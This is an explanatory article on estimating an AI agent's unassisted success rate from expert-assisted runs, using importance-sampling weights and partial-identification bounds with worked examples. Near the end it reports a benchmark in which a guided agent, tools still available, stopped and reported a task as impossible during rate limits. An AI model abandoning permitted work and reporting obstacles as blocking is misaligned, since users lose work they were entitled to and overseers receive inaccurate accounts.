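# Estimating an AI agent's unassisted success rate from runs in which an expert intervened

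## Assisted runs and the success rate they leave unknown

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act in an environment step by step, for example by running commands, clicking through a program, sending messages, and reading the results. Evaluators measure agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. Often a person watches the agent work and sometimes helps. The evaluator then wants to know how often the agent would have succeeded alone, which the records of helped runs don't show directly.

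This kind of problem predates language models. In medicine, doctors change a treatment as the patient's condition changes, and researchers then ask how patients would have fared under a different treatment rule. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and reward, the problem is called off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one decision rule would do from data that a different rule produced.

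### Agents, runs and interventions

A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions from the start of a task to its end. The history at each decision, written h, is everything recorded up to that point, including any action the agent has proposed but not yet executed. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. Language models sample their output from such probabilities, so the same agent's runs on the same task differ, and some succeed while others fail.

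"The same agent" also needs a definition. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) holds constant the model, the harness (the software that turns the model's output into actions) and the set-up of the environment. Changing any of these may change the success probability.

An intervention is any act by which an expert changes what the agent does or knows during a run. The mildest kind is choosing, where the agent offers several candidate actions and the expert picks the one to execute, so every action still comes from the agent. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examines one such procedure, in which the expert reads the candidates from most to least likely and stops at the first that seems to make progress. In hinting, the expert adds to what the agent knows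 but leaves the actions to it. In editing, the expert replaces an action before it takes effect, such as by correcting a database command the agent was about to run.

In a takeover, the expert goes further and operates the environment directly for a while, then hands control back. The agent continues from a situation it may never have reached by itself. Finally, the expert may repair the environment, for example by restarting a crashed server or restoring a lost file. This affects the agent only through what it observes next.

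An assisted run is any run that an expert was free to interrupt, whether or not the expert did so. An assisted run in which the expert never stepped in is called an untouched run. It still counts as assisted because the expert watched it and chose not to intervene, and that choice may have depended a good deal on how the run was going.

### What "unassisted" means

The unassisted success rate, V, is the probability that the agent completes the task when no expert can intervene and the model, tools, grading, and budget of steps, time and money stay the same. If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, V is the expected value of Y over runs that the agent produces alone. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, express V as the value of the policy that never intervenes.

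V is defined for a task or a stated mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three quarters of the work is the harder task, the agent's rate over the mix is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. A different mix would give a different rate for the same agent.

Even with the task fixed, evaluators who accept this definition can measure different things if they handle the agent's requests for help differently. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, has a mode in which the agent can call a tool to ask a human for help. To measure unassisted success, one evaluator might remove the tool, which changes what the agent has to work with. Another might keep the tool but leave questions unanswered, so that an agent that waits for a reply runs out of time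 and fails. A third might send an automatic message that no help is available, and the agent would then make its best guess. For an agent that often asks for help, these could produce three quite different values of V.

Step budgets raise a similar difficulty. ProSoftArena caps its middle level of tasks at 55 steps, and if an expert's clicks do not count towards the cap, an assisted run can include more steps than the agent would have had alone. The treatment of crashes also affects the rate. In *Memphis*, a simulated task in which an agent manages two workers in Cairo, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) void and rerun any trial that fails for technical reasons, such as a simulator call that takes more than ten minutes. An evaluator who counted such trials as failures would report a lower rate. Neither convention is wrong, but the evaluator has to choose one before estimating anything, because the success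 rate is not defined until then.

### Why not just leave the agent alone?

The obvious way to estimate the agent's unassisted success rate, V, is to run the agent N times without an expert and report the fraction of successes. The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that average, so it measures how much the estimate would change from one repetition to the next. If the runs are independent, the fraction of successes has zero bias and a variance of V(1 − V)/N.

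Counting successes over repeated unassisted runs works well for an agent that succeeds about half the time, but badly when success is rare. Evaluators often care about rare successes, because even a small chance that an agent completes a dangerous task may be unacceptable. Højmark and colleagues note that the expected number of runs until the first success is 1/V, where V is the agent's success rate. At V = 1% that is 100 runs, and there is still a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them succeeds. The standard deviation of the estimate from those 100 runs is about one percentage point, as large as the success rate itself.

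A series of failures also leaves the success rate uncertain. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call a record with no successes a "clean sheet" in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. If the success rate is V, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − V)ⁿ. With n = 100 and V = 3%, this is just under 5%, so zero successes in 100 runs are consistent with rates of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failures. One trial of Memphis takes OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 4 to 10 hours, so 3,000 trials would take at least 12,000 hours of agent time for a single task.

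Evaluators therefore help the agent, because an expert who gets it past the step where it always gets stuck can find out whether it could do the rest. A handful of assisted runs may also contain more successes than hundreds of unassisted ones. Other records of assisted work accumulate without anyone planning an evaluation. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on building a language model for research and engineering, draws on 769 task records from 56 people who worked with agents on the project. The agents frequently proposed methods and carried out revisions, while the humans steered the work and made most of the final decisions. Such records take no extra effort to collect, but their success rate measures the agent and the human together, so as an estimate of V it can be precise but badly biased.

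### How much difference help makes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, gives some idea of how common assisted success is. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded the cases it could not settle. Some of the interventions may have saved the run, and others may have come from impatience or a change of mind. The published figure does not separate them, so it does not show how many of those tasks the agents would have failed without help.

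ProSoftArena comes closer to a direct comparison, because it ran the same agents with and without a human who could take over. On middle-level tasks in the code editor VSCode, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 6.7% of the time alone and 66.7% with takeover. The human stepped in 3.9 times per task on average and worked for about a minute in all. GPT-5 went from 26.7% to 73.3%. These are small samples (the percentages would fit 15 tasks), and newer models have long overtaken both. GPT-5 succeeded four times as often as Qwen2.5-VL when each worked alone, but the two were within seven points of each other when a human could take over, and on the easiest level both reached 100%. Apparently, almost any agent can have a high assisted success rate if the expert is good enough.

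A hint can change an agent's result as much as a takeover can. In Memphis the agent has to get the workers to buy parts, have them wired and deliver as many USB desk lamps as possible. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial on its own and 9.2 when given a single page on where to buy parts and who could wire them. If success means delivering nine lamps, which a reference plan by Ahmed and Khalil achieves, Sol succeeded in none of five trials without the page and in three of five with it. Claude Opus 5.5 gained much less from the same page, rising from 2.2 lamps to 4.6. Ahmed and Khalil wrote the hint around Sol's mistakes and warn that it may favour Sol. Subtracting a standard allowance for help from an assisted score is therefore unreliable, because the size of the allowance depends on the agent as well as on the hint.

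Help can also cause failures, so a failure in an assisted run does not prove that the agent would have failed alone. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) compares the same 165 web tasks with and without a written guide for the agent. With the guide, the agent solved 20 tasks that it had failed without it and failed 14 that it had solved, a net gain of six. In one of those 14 tasks, the agent followed an incomplete hint about a nearby place. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) likewise found that natural-language interventions during a run fixed some failures but caused others, and did not consistently improve the pass rate.

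### One hundred assisted runs

In a made-up example of how this affects an estimate, an evaluator runs one agent on one task 100 times while an expert watches and may step in at any moment.

| | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| With at least one intervention | 70 | 48 | 69% |
| All assisted runs | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The overall success rate of 60% estimates how often the agent succeeds with this expert available, since the expert intervened in 48 of the 60 successful runs. Excluding the 70 runs with interventions gives 40%, from 12 successes in 30 runs. This may not be the agent's unassisted success rate either, because those 30 are not a random sample of the agent's runs. The expert chose to leave them alone, for reasons that the log may not contain.

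The missing piece has a simple form. Take the 70 runs in which the expert intervened and imagine each of them continuing from the moment just before the first intervention with no help at all. Let q be the fraction that would have succeeded. Provided that the expert's mere presence did not change how the agent behaved, the untouched runs already show what the agent does alone, and so

V ≈ 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × q = 0.12 + 0.70q.

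The 40% estimate is right only if q is also 40%, meaning that without help, the runs the expert interrupted would have succeeded at the same rate as the runs the expert left alone. The 60% estimate requires q to be 69%, which would mean that the expert's help did not change the overall number of successes.

Suppose the expert stepped in only when the agent was stuck, and 10% of the assisted runs would have succeeded unaided. Then V is 0.12 + 0.07 = 19%, and both estimates are far too high. Or suppose the expert gave up on runs that looked lost and instead tidied up runs that were nearly finished, 60% of which would have succeeded anyway. Then V is 0.12 + 0.42 = 54%, and the careful evaluator's 40% is too low. Both accounts produce the same table, so the data put only wide limits on V.

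The comparison between the first two rows is misleading in the same way. Runs with help succeeded 29 points more often than runs without, but if the expert helped stuck runs, the help raised their success rate by 59 points (from 10% to 69%), and if the expert improved promising ones, it raised their rate by 9. Sawarni and colleagues note more generally that records of ordinary runs can suggest where an intervention might matter but cannot, by themselves, establish its effect.

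Collecting more runs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove any bias. The 40% from 30 untouched runs has a standard error, the typical size of its chance fluctuation, of about 9 percentage points. With 10,000 assisted runs in the same proportions, 3,000 would be untouched, and the standard error would fall below one point. But if the expert had been rescuing stuck runs, the estimate would still be about 40% and V would still be 19%.

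## Treating a steered run as a sample from another policy

Weighting the runs unequally may remove the bias even if extra runs cannot. If a sequence of events is twice as likely when the expert is on hand as when the agent works alone, each assisted run that follows that sequence should count half. This is importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to estimate an average over another. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces its use for small probabilities back to work on nuclear shielding in 1950.

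*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied the technique to sequences of decisions. In its terms, the target policy is the rule being evaluated and the behaviour policy is the rule that generated the data. For a steered run, the target policy is the agent alone, and the behaviour policy is the agent and the expert together.

### The agent and the expert as one policy

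At each step the expert either steps in and chooses the action, with probability e(h), or lets the agent's own choice go ahead. Write π(a | h) for the probability that the agent chooses action a after history h, and q(a | h) for the probability that the expert chooses it, having stepped in. The environment then receives action a with probability

b(a | h) = (1 − e(h)) π(a | h) + e(h) q(a | h).

The actions in a steered run come from a mixture of the agent's distribution and the expert's. If the agent picks the right file half the time, the expert always picks it, and the expert steps in 40% of the time, the probability of picking the right file is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70%.

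This formula assumes that the expert decides whether to intervene before seeing the agent's proposal. In practice, most experts read the proposal first. The method is then the same but the arithmetic changes, as a later example shows.

### Why the environment drops out

A run alternates between observations o and actions a, so its probability is a product with two factors per step:

P(run, agent alone) = ∏ P(oₜ | what came before) × π(aₜ | hₜ)

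P(run, agent and expert) = ∏ P(oₜ | what came before) × b(aₜ | hₜ)

The unassisted success rate V is the sum of the first quantity over all successful runs. With Y again standing for a run's outcome, multiplying and dividing by the second quantity gives

V = Σ Y × [P(run, agent alone) / P(run, agent and expert)] × P(run, agent and expert).

The right-hand side is an average over assisted runs, with each outcome multiplied by the ratio in brackets. That ratio is the importance weight, W. The environment's probabilities appear above and below the line and cancel, which leaves

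W = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) / b(aₜ | hₜ).

The evaluator estimates V by averaging W × Y over all the assisted runs, including those that failed or received a weight of zero.

The method depends on this cancellation, because nobody knows the probability that a website will return a particular page or a compiler a particular error. Precup and colleagues worked with environments whose current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation for language-model agents, with the whole history in place of the state.

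The observation factors cancel from the ratio only if the environment responds to an action in the same way no matter who performed it. An expert who restarts a crashed server directly changes the probability of the next observation, so the two factors for that observation differ and stay in the ratio.

The method also needs support, meaning that anything the agent might do alone has some chance of appearing in the data. Precup and colleagues require the behaviour policy to give every action a non-zero probability in every state. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) give a weaker condition. For a success rate, it requires only that the behaviour policy could produce every run in which the agent would succeed alone.

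### Two ways to weight a run

Sometimes the log shows only when the expert stepped in. The evaluator can treat this flag as part of what happened at each step. When the agent works alone, an action without a flag has probability π(a | h). In an assisted run it has probability (1 − e(h)) π(a | h). The agent's probabilities cancel too, and the step contributes a factor of 1/(1 − e(h)). A step with a flag could never occur in an unassisted run, so its factor is zero. The flag weight is therefore

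W = ∏ 1/(1 − e(hₜ)) if the run is untouched, and 0 otherwise.

Each unassisted run stands in for similar runs in which the expert intervened. The evaluator doesn't need the model's probabilities, which helps when the developer does not publish them. The evaluator does have to know e(h), however, and learns nothing from the outcomes of assisted runs.

The alternative is to ignore who acted and ask only how likely the action was. An expert often does something that the agent might well have done, and a run containing such an action is informative about the agent. The factor for each step is then

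π/b = 1 / [(1 − e) + e × q/π],

which is never more than 1/(1 − e) and reaches that limit for actions the expert would never take. With this mixture weight, helped runs count as well, provided that the evaluator knows both π and q.

Hesterberg recommends limiting the weights in importance sampling with a "defensive mixture", in which a fraction λ of the draws comes from the target distribution itself, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. He generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In assisted runs, the agent's own choices limit the weight at every step in the same way without anyone planning it, but these limits multiply as a run gets longer.

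Among all assisted runs with the same actions and observations, whether or not the expert intervened, the average flag weight is exactly the mixture weight. Averaging removes the randomness in who happened to act, so the mixture weight never has higher variance than the flag weight. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, describe the general version, the "balance heuristic", in which a sample's weight does not depend on which component of the mixture produced it. The heuristic comes from computer graphics, where it is used in simulating the paths of light through a scene.

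### A task with two choices

Suppose a task has two steps, each with a right and a wrong choice, and succeeds only if both choices are right. The agent chooses correctly with probability 0.5 at each step, whatever happened before, so its unassisted success rate V is 0.25. At each step, the expert takes over at random with probability 0.4 and always chooses correctly. Each step of an assisted run therefore goes right with probability 0.7, and assisted runs succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

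An untouched run has a flag weight of 1/0.6² = 2.78. A successful run, helped or not, has a mixture weight of (0.5/0.7)² = 0.51. In 100 assisted runs, the evaluator can expect the following:

| | Runs | Successes | Flag weight of a success | Mixture weight of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 36 | 9 | 2.78 | 0.51 |
| Helped | 64 | 40 | 0 | 0.51 |

The flag weights give 9 × 2.78 / 100 = 0.25, and the mixture weights give 49 × 0.51 / 100 = 0.25. Both recover the unassisted success rate from data in which nearly half the runs succeeded.

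The two weightings differ greatly in precision. If a successful run has probability s and weight w, the variance of a single run's contribution is sw² − V², which is 0.632 with flag weights and 0.065 with mixture weights. The variance for an unassisted run is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. For a standard error of five percentage points, the evaluator would need about 253 assisted runs with flag weights or 26 with mixture weights, compared with 75 unassisted runs.

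More help makes the gap wider:

| Intervention probability per step | Assisted success rate | Variance per run, flag weight | Variance per run, mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.328 | 0.111 |
| 0.4 | 49% | 0.632 | 0.065 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 6.188 | 0.015 |

Each further intervention costs the flag method another run. The mixture method gains a success, and it knows how much to discount it.

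In this example the expert steps in at random. An expert might instead read each proposal, never interrupt a right one, and interrupt a wrong one 80% of the time. The overall intervention rate is still 40% per step, but e now depends on the proposed action as well as on what came before. Of 100 runs, 36 are again untouched, but 25 of those succeed, a success rate of 69%, almost three times V.

The flag weight corrects this completely. The expert never interrupts a right proposal, so its factor is 1/(1 − 0) = 1, and each untouched success counts once. The estimate is 25 successes out of all 100 runs. Its variance is 0.1875, the same as for unassisted runs, because the expert never intervenes in a run that the agent would have completed successfully alone. With the mixture weight, the right choice has probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 per step, and the variance falls to 0.015. These calculations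 require the evaluator to know that the expert never interrupts right proposals and misses one wrong proposal in five.

### Why steering can improve precision

An evaluator can learn more about an agent by intervening than by leaving it alone, because failures carry little information when success is rare. Owen shows that the ideal sampling distribution for a nonnegative quantity is proportional to the quantity times its probability under the target distribution. For a success rate V, this means drawing only successful runs, in the same proportions as the agent would produce them. Every run then has Y = 1 and a weight of exactly V, so the estimate has zero variance.

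Sampling from this distribution requires already knowing V, but a competent expert moves the data towards it. Suppose the agent chooses correctly only 10% of the time at each of the two steps, so that V is 1%. If an expert steps in at random 40% of the time, assisted runs succeed 21% of the time. The variance per run with mixture weights is 0.00037, compared with 0.0099 for unassisted runs. A hundred assisted runs would therefore estimate V about as precisely as 2,700 unassisted ones.

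An incompetent expert raises the variance. In the original example, an expert who always chose wrongly would raise it to 0.632, the same as with flag weights. A bound in Owen's slides, applied to the 36% chance that a run stays untouched, gives 0.632 as the highest possible variance. So the defensive share of the agent's own runs limits the variance but does not guarantee that it will be lower than in unassisted testing.

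The evaluator can improve the estimate further by using probabilities that are already known. If 53 of 100 assisted runs succeed, the mixture estimate is 0.27, but the expected number of successes under the model of the agent and the expert is only 49. Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, use regression to correct for such chance deviations. As He and Owen state the result, the estimate with the best regression coefficients is at least as precise as one that uses only the samples from the best component of the mixture, even if nobody knows which component that is. In the two-step example, the best component consists of the runs in which the expert makes both choices. The regression then returns exactly 0.25 however many runs succeed. The example makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes full knowledge of how the agent and the expert choose.

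Adding up the weighted failures and subtracting the result from one can give a much noisier estimate than adding up the weighted successes, although the two methods sound equivalent. In the first version of the example, using failures gives a variance of 0.727 per run, eleven times that of using successes, because failures have the largest and most variable weights.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs can also make the estimate worse. Precup and colleagues say that this "weighted" version is often faster and more stable. With a constant e, it helps the flag method, where it gives the success rate among untouched runs and lowers the variance from 0.632 to about 0.52. But it raises the variance of the mixture method from 0.065 to about 0.15. Hesterberg likewise found it worse for estimating small probabilities. Owen gives a lower bound on its variance, which is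 0.14 here, and *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) proposes a modified procedure to get below this bound.

### When the actions are text

In the two-step task, the agent and the expert choose between the same two options. A language model writes its actions as strings of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens.

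Any exact string is improbable, even under the model that wrote it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The average negative log-probability a model assigned to its own actions was 10.25, or a probability of about one in 28,000. For actions written by a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, it was 12.20, or about one in 200,000. A human expert has different habits of abbreviation and layout, so the agent would probably assign the expert's actions even lower probabilities.

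A small probability does no harm by itself, because the weight is a ratio. But the expert and the agent rarely write the same string, which can raise the variance. Suppose that in the two-step task the agent has 1,000 equally likely ways of wording the right choice, and the expert always uses one of them. That exact wording has probability 0.0005 under the agent and just over 0.4 in the assisted runs. An expert's step therefore gets a factor of about 0.001, and nearly every agent's step gets the maximum of 1.67. The variance rises from 0.065 to 0.631, within a thousandth of the flag method's. The choices and their consequences are the same as before, so the difference in wording alone has removed nearly all of the advantage over the flag method.

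When the expert is human, q is also unknown, because the probabilities of everything they might have typed are not available. Without q, the evaluator cannot compute b for the expert's action and has to go back to the flags.

Importance sampling may be unreliable even when the probabilities are known. Liu and colleagues used it to predict how language models would perform from runs by a different model, and supplied the behaviour model's true token probabilities. The predicted ranking of the agents correlated negatively with the real ranking in five of six comparisons. Their case is harder than an assisted run in one respect, because none of the data came from the agents being evaluated, so no defensive share limited the weights.

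Training methods for language models often use smaller weights to avoid such extremes. One method takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a correct importance weight. In the two-step example, the analogous shortcut takes the square root of the run's weight, which gives an estimate of 0.35 instead of 0.25. A learning algorithm may tolerate this error, but an evaluator uses the weights to remove such bias.

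### Grouping actions by effect

The natural remedy is to compare what the actions do. Two commands that list the same directory with their options in a different order belong in one group, as do two edits that leave a file identical. The agent's probability for a group is the sum of its probabilities for all the strings in it:

π(group | h) = Σ π(a | h), over every string a in the group.

With the 1,000 wordings in one group, the factor for the right choice is 0.5/0.7 again and the variance returns to 0.065.

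No one can list every string with a given effect, or every chain of reasoning the agent might write first. The evaluator can instead have the agent propose many actions from the same history, without executing them, and count how many fall into the group. This introduces some error, because the estimated proportion appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. With ten fresh proposals at each step, the average estimate in the two-step example is 0.237, slightly below the true 0.25. More proposals shrink this error, but if the agent has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing what the expert did, even a hundred proposals will usually contain no example. The same method could estimate q when the expert is another language model, but a human can hardly make the same choice afresh a hundred times.

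The groups must also be the right size. The sum is valid only if everything that happens after an action depends on the action's group and not on its exact string. "Lists the directory" probably meets this condition, but "fixes the query" may not, since the expert's fix could be cleaner or faster than the agent's. Suppose that after the expert makes the right choice at the first step, the agent makes the right choice at the second 80% of the time instead of 50%. If the evaluator groups the expert's first choice with the agent's, the estimate of the agent's success rate becomes 0.34, which partly reflects the expert's skill. Smaller groups would avoid this, but the expert and the agent would again have too little in common.

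Language models add a further difficulty because the agent keeps reading what the expert wrote. Two commands that do the same thing to the computer may still affect the agent's next action differently, especially if one follows the agent's own reasoning and the other appears without explanation. Recording every command in a standard form can reduce this difference, but the record will still lack the reasoning the agent would have written before giving the same command.

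Much of this difficulty disappears when the expert only picks from actions the agent has proposed. Højmark and colleagues also analyse this procedure as importance sampling.

### Why a hint gives a run zero weight

When the expert gives a hint, for example that the server listens on port 8443, there is no expert action to compare, but the agent's history now contains the expert's sentence. An agent working alone would never receive that sentence, so its probability of reaching this history is zero. That zero factor makes the whole product zero, however ordinary the agent's later actions are.

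An evaluator can easily make the mistake of starting the calculation after the hint and using the hinted history for both π and b. The ratio for each of the agent's own actions is then one, and the run enters the average at full weight. If the expert in the two-step example gave a hint instead of acting, and the agent always followed it, every run would get a weight of one and the estimate would be 49%, the assisted success rate.

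The evaluator can avoid the zero by leaving the hint out of the history and treating it as an influence on the agent's choice. Then q(a | h) is the agent's own distribution given the hint, and the evaluator can compute both probabilities by running the model over the same text with and without the hint. This is one of the few cases where q is easy to obtain. But the hint normally stays in the agent's context, so the evaluator has to compare the probabilities for every later action as well. Deleting the hint after one action helps only if the agent hasn't copied the advice into its notes.

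Weighting also works only for hints that make an already plausible action more likely. A reminder to run the tests may raise the probability of running them from 30% to 90%, and the run keeps a useful weight. If the hint is a password, an agent without it would almost never type the same characters, so the weight is again almost zero.

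## What the runs cannot reveal when the expert always steps in

If the expert always steps in at a certain point, the runs never include what the agent would have done there, and reweighting them cannot recover it. This is a much more serious problem than a run with zero weight, which wastes the expert's time but does not distort the estimate, because the agent alone would never have produced it.

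### The direction of support

Support, as Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) define it in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, requires the data to cover whatever the agent might do alone, but the data may also contain things it would never do.

Suppose the expert sometimes logs in through an administrator's console that the agent cannot open. Those runs get a weight of zero, so the evaluator learns little from them despite the expense of running them. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the expert sometimes leaves the agent to handle the same situation alone.

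With flag weights, the condition concerns only e(h), the probability that the expert steps in after history h. Sawarni and colleagues require a positive probability for every choice, to intervene or not, that the target policy would make. An agent working alone corresponds to a policy of never intervening, so e(h) may be zero anywhere but must be below one after every history the agent could reach by itself.

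If the evaluator also knows the action probabilities, support can hold even where e(h) = 1. Every action at that point comes from the expert, so b(a | h) = q(a | h), and the mixture weight still works if the expert sometimes takes each action the agent might take. For example, an agent might recover from a failed login by looking up the password in a settings file. If the expert sometimes does the same, the evaluator can see from the runs what happens next. But experts usually step in to do something the agent would not have done, so the evaluator can't count on this.

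### Two agents with the same logs

Suppose a task begins with a login. In 40% of runs, the agent logs in at the first attempt and then completes the task three times out of four. In the other 60%, the login fails, and the expert always steps in at once and opens the session through the administrator's console. The agent then also completes the task three times out of four.

Two quite different agents could fit this description. Left alone after a failed login, agent A would find another way in and complete the task half the time. Agent B would retype the same password until it ran out of steps. Their unassisted success rates are

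V(A) = 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 60%

V(B) = 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0 = 30%.

Yet their logs have exactly the same distribution. The probability of a log is a product over its steps, and the two agents differ only in π(a | h) for histories where the login has failed and nobody has helped. In assisted runs, π(a | h) is multiplied by 1 − e(h), which is zero for those histories because e(h) = 1, so the difference has no effect.

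Any estimate is calculated from the logs, so its average, m, must be the same for both agents. If m is 60%, it is right for A and 30 points too high for B. If m is 45%, it is 15 points too low for A and 15 points too high for B, and no weighting method can bring the bias below 15 points for both.

More runs of this kind would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same distribution. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even with unlimited data. Solving an identification problem requires new knowledge or a different kind of data.

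The model's token probabilities are not enough either. An evaluator might use them to work out that the agent would open a settings file after a failed login. But if no run has opened that file, the logs do not show whether it contains a working password. To find out, someone would have to collect new data by continuing a run from that point without help.

The usual formulas still return a number, so the problem is easy to miss. With flag weights, each untouched run in the login example counts once and every other run counts zero. Averaging the weighted successes over all runs gives 30%. Dividing their total by the sum of the weights gives 75%. Averaging the weighted failures over all runs and subtracting the result from one gives 90%. With full support, all three would approach V as the runs accumulated. Here they differ because the 30% treats all the missing runs as failures, the 90% treats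 them all as successes, and the 75% gives them the same success rate as the untouched runs.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the plain weighted average falls short by exactly the reward the target policy would have earned from unsupported actions. For agent A, that is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 points. In their experiments on learning from logged data, plain weighting did much worse when they moved the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0. The shift doesn't change which actions are better, but plain weighting counts a missing outcome as zero, which is the worst possible reward on the first scale and the best on the second.

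The weights can also reveal missing support. On average, the mean weight plus the probability of unsupported behaviour equals one. In the login example the mean weight is 0.4, so 60% of the agent's unassisted runs would pass through a situation that never appears in the data. In a small sample, however, a low mean weight does not distinguish an expert who always steps in from one who nearly always does. If the expert did not step in after one failed login in a hundred, 50 runs would usually contain no such case, and the mean weight would again be about 0.4.

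### Bounds without any assumption about the expert

Even without support, the logs rule out some values of V. In the earlier example of 100 assisted runs, V = 0.12 + 0.70q, where q is the unknown fraction of the 70 runs with interventions that would have succeeded without help. Since q must lie between zero and one,

12% ≤ V ≤ 82%.

V is at least the share of runs that were untouched and successful, here 12%. It is at most one minus the share that were untouched and failed, here 100% − 18% = 82%. Manski derives bounds of this form for any bounded outcome that researchers observe in only part of a population. For a success rate, the width of the bounds equals the share of missing outcomes, here 70 percentage points. Molinari's survey of such methods, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), proves that tightening the bounds requires a further assumption. An agent with any V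 between 12% and 82% could have produced the same records.

This calculation requires only a fair sample of runs and an agent that behaves the same whether or not someone is watching. The evaluator doesn't need to know the intervention probabilities or why the expert stepped in. Sampling error widens the range slightly. Extending it by two standard errors at each end gives roughly 6% to 90%, or 11% to 83% with 10,000 runs in the same proportions. The other 70 points of width would remain however many such runs were collected.

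An evaluator can still use such a wide range to determine whether the agent can do a dangerous task more than 5% of the time, but not whether it succeeds more than half the time.

A second expert with different habits can narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns runs to the original expert or to a colleague who prefers to let hopeless runs fail and intervene in promising ones. The colleague leaves 50 of 100 runs alone, of which 5 succeed and 45 fail, so V, the agent's unassisted success rate, is between 5% and 55%. V can't depend on who was watching, so it must satisfy both experts' bounds, which places it between 12% and 55%. Molinari calls these intersection bounds. If the two ranges had not overlapped, the evaluator would have known that something was wrong, for example that one expert's presence had changed how the agent behaved.

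### What assumptions about help add

To narrow the range with a single expert, the evaluator has to assume something about the 70 runs. Molinari recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range, so readers can see which part of the answer comes from the data.

A natural assumption is that help never turns a success into a failure. Of the 70 runs with interventions, 22 failed, and under this assumption they would also have failed without help. At most 48 could have succeeded alone. Adding the 12 successes in runs without interventions, V is at most (12 + 48)/100 = 60%, which is the assisted success rate. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, worked out what this kind of assumption implies in general. The assumption doesn't restrict who receives the treatment, so the bound holds whatever the expert's reasons for stepping in.

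The upper limit of 60% actually survives some harmful help. Let r be the share of all runs that help rescues and s the share that it spoils. The assisted success rate is then V + r − s, which gives

V = 0.60 − r + s.

So V is at most 60% whenever help rescues at least as many runs as it spoils.

A much stronger assumption is that the expert stepped in only on runs where the agent would certainly have failed, not just runs where it was doing badly. Then q = 0 and V is exactly 12%.

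Sachdeva and colleagues make the equivalent assumption, that every unsupported action earns the lowest possible reward, to stop a learning algorithm from choosing actions that nobody has tried. The assumption is cautious for that purpose, but it is the least cautious choice for an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities, because it gives the lowest success rate that fits the data.

| Assumption about the 70 runs with interventions | Range for V |
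|---|---|
| None | 12% to 82% |
| Help spoiled at most 5 more runs than it rescued | 12% to 65% |
| Help rescued at least as many runs as it spoiled | 12% to 60% |
| At most one in ten would have succeeded alone | 12% to 19% |
| None would have succeeded alone | 12% |

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) advises researchers to drop an assumption if the data contradict it. Here the data can't contradict any of the assumptions in the table, since they all concern outcomes that nobody saw. Evidence about these assumptions has to come from experiments that ran agents both with and without help.

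### Evidence on whether help hurts

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested recovery advice on agents that had to create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The test software injected faults such as rate limits, where the server refuses requests for a few seconds. An agent that tried to finish too early received either a neutral message to take one more turn or guidance that listed the unfinished steps and told it to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked.

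With GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model, only the guided agent succeeded in 2 of 216 matched pairs, and only the neutral one succeeded in 20. All 20 involved rate limits. Each time, the guided agent still had its tools but called none of them and reported that it could not finish. Gupta suggests that the instruction about blocked steps may be responsible but could not isolate the cause. Two other older models showed no clear difference. In a separate experiment, the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with guidance in 17 of 215 pairs and better in none.

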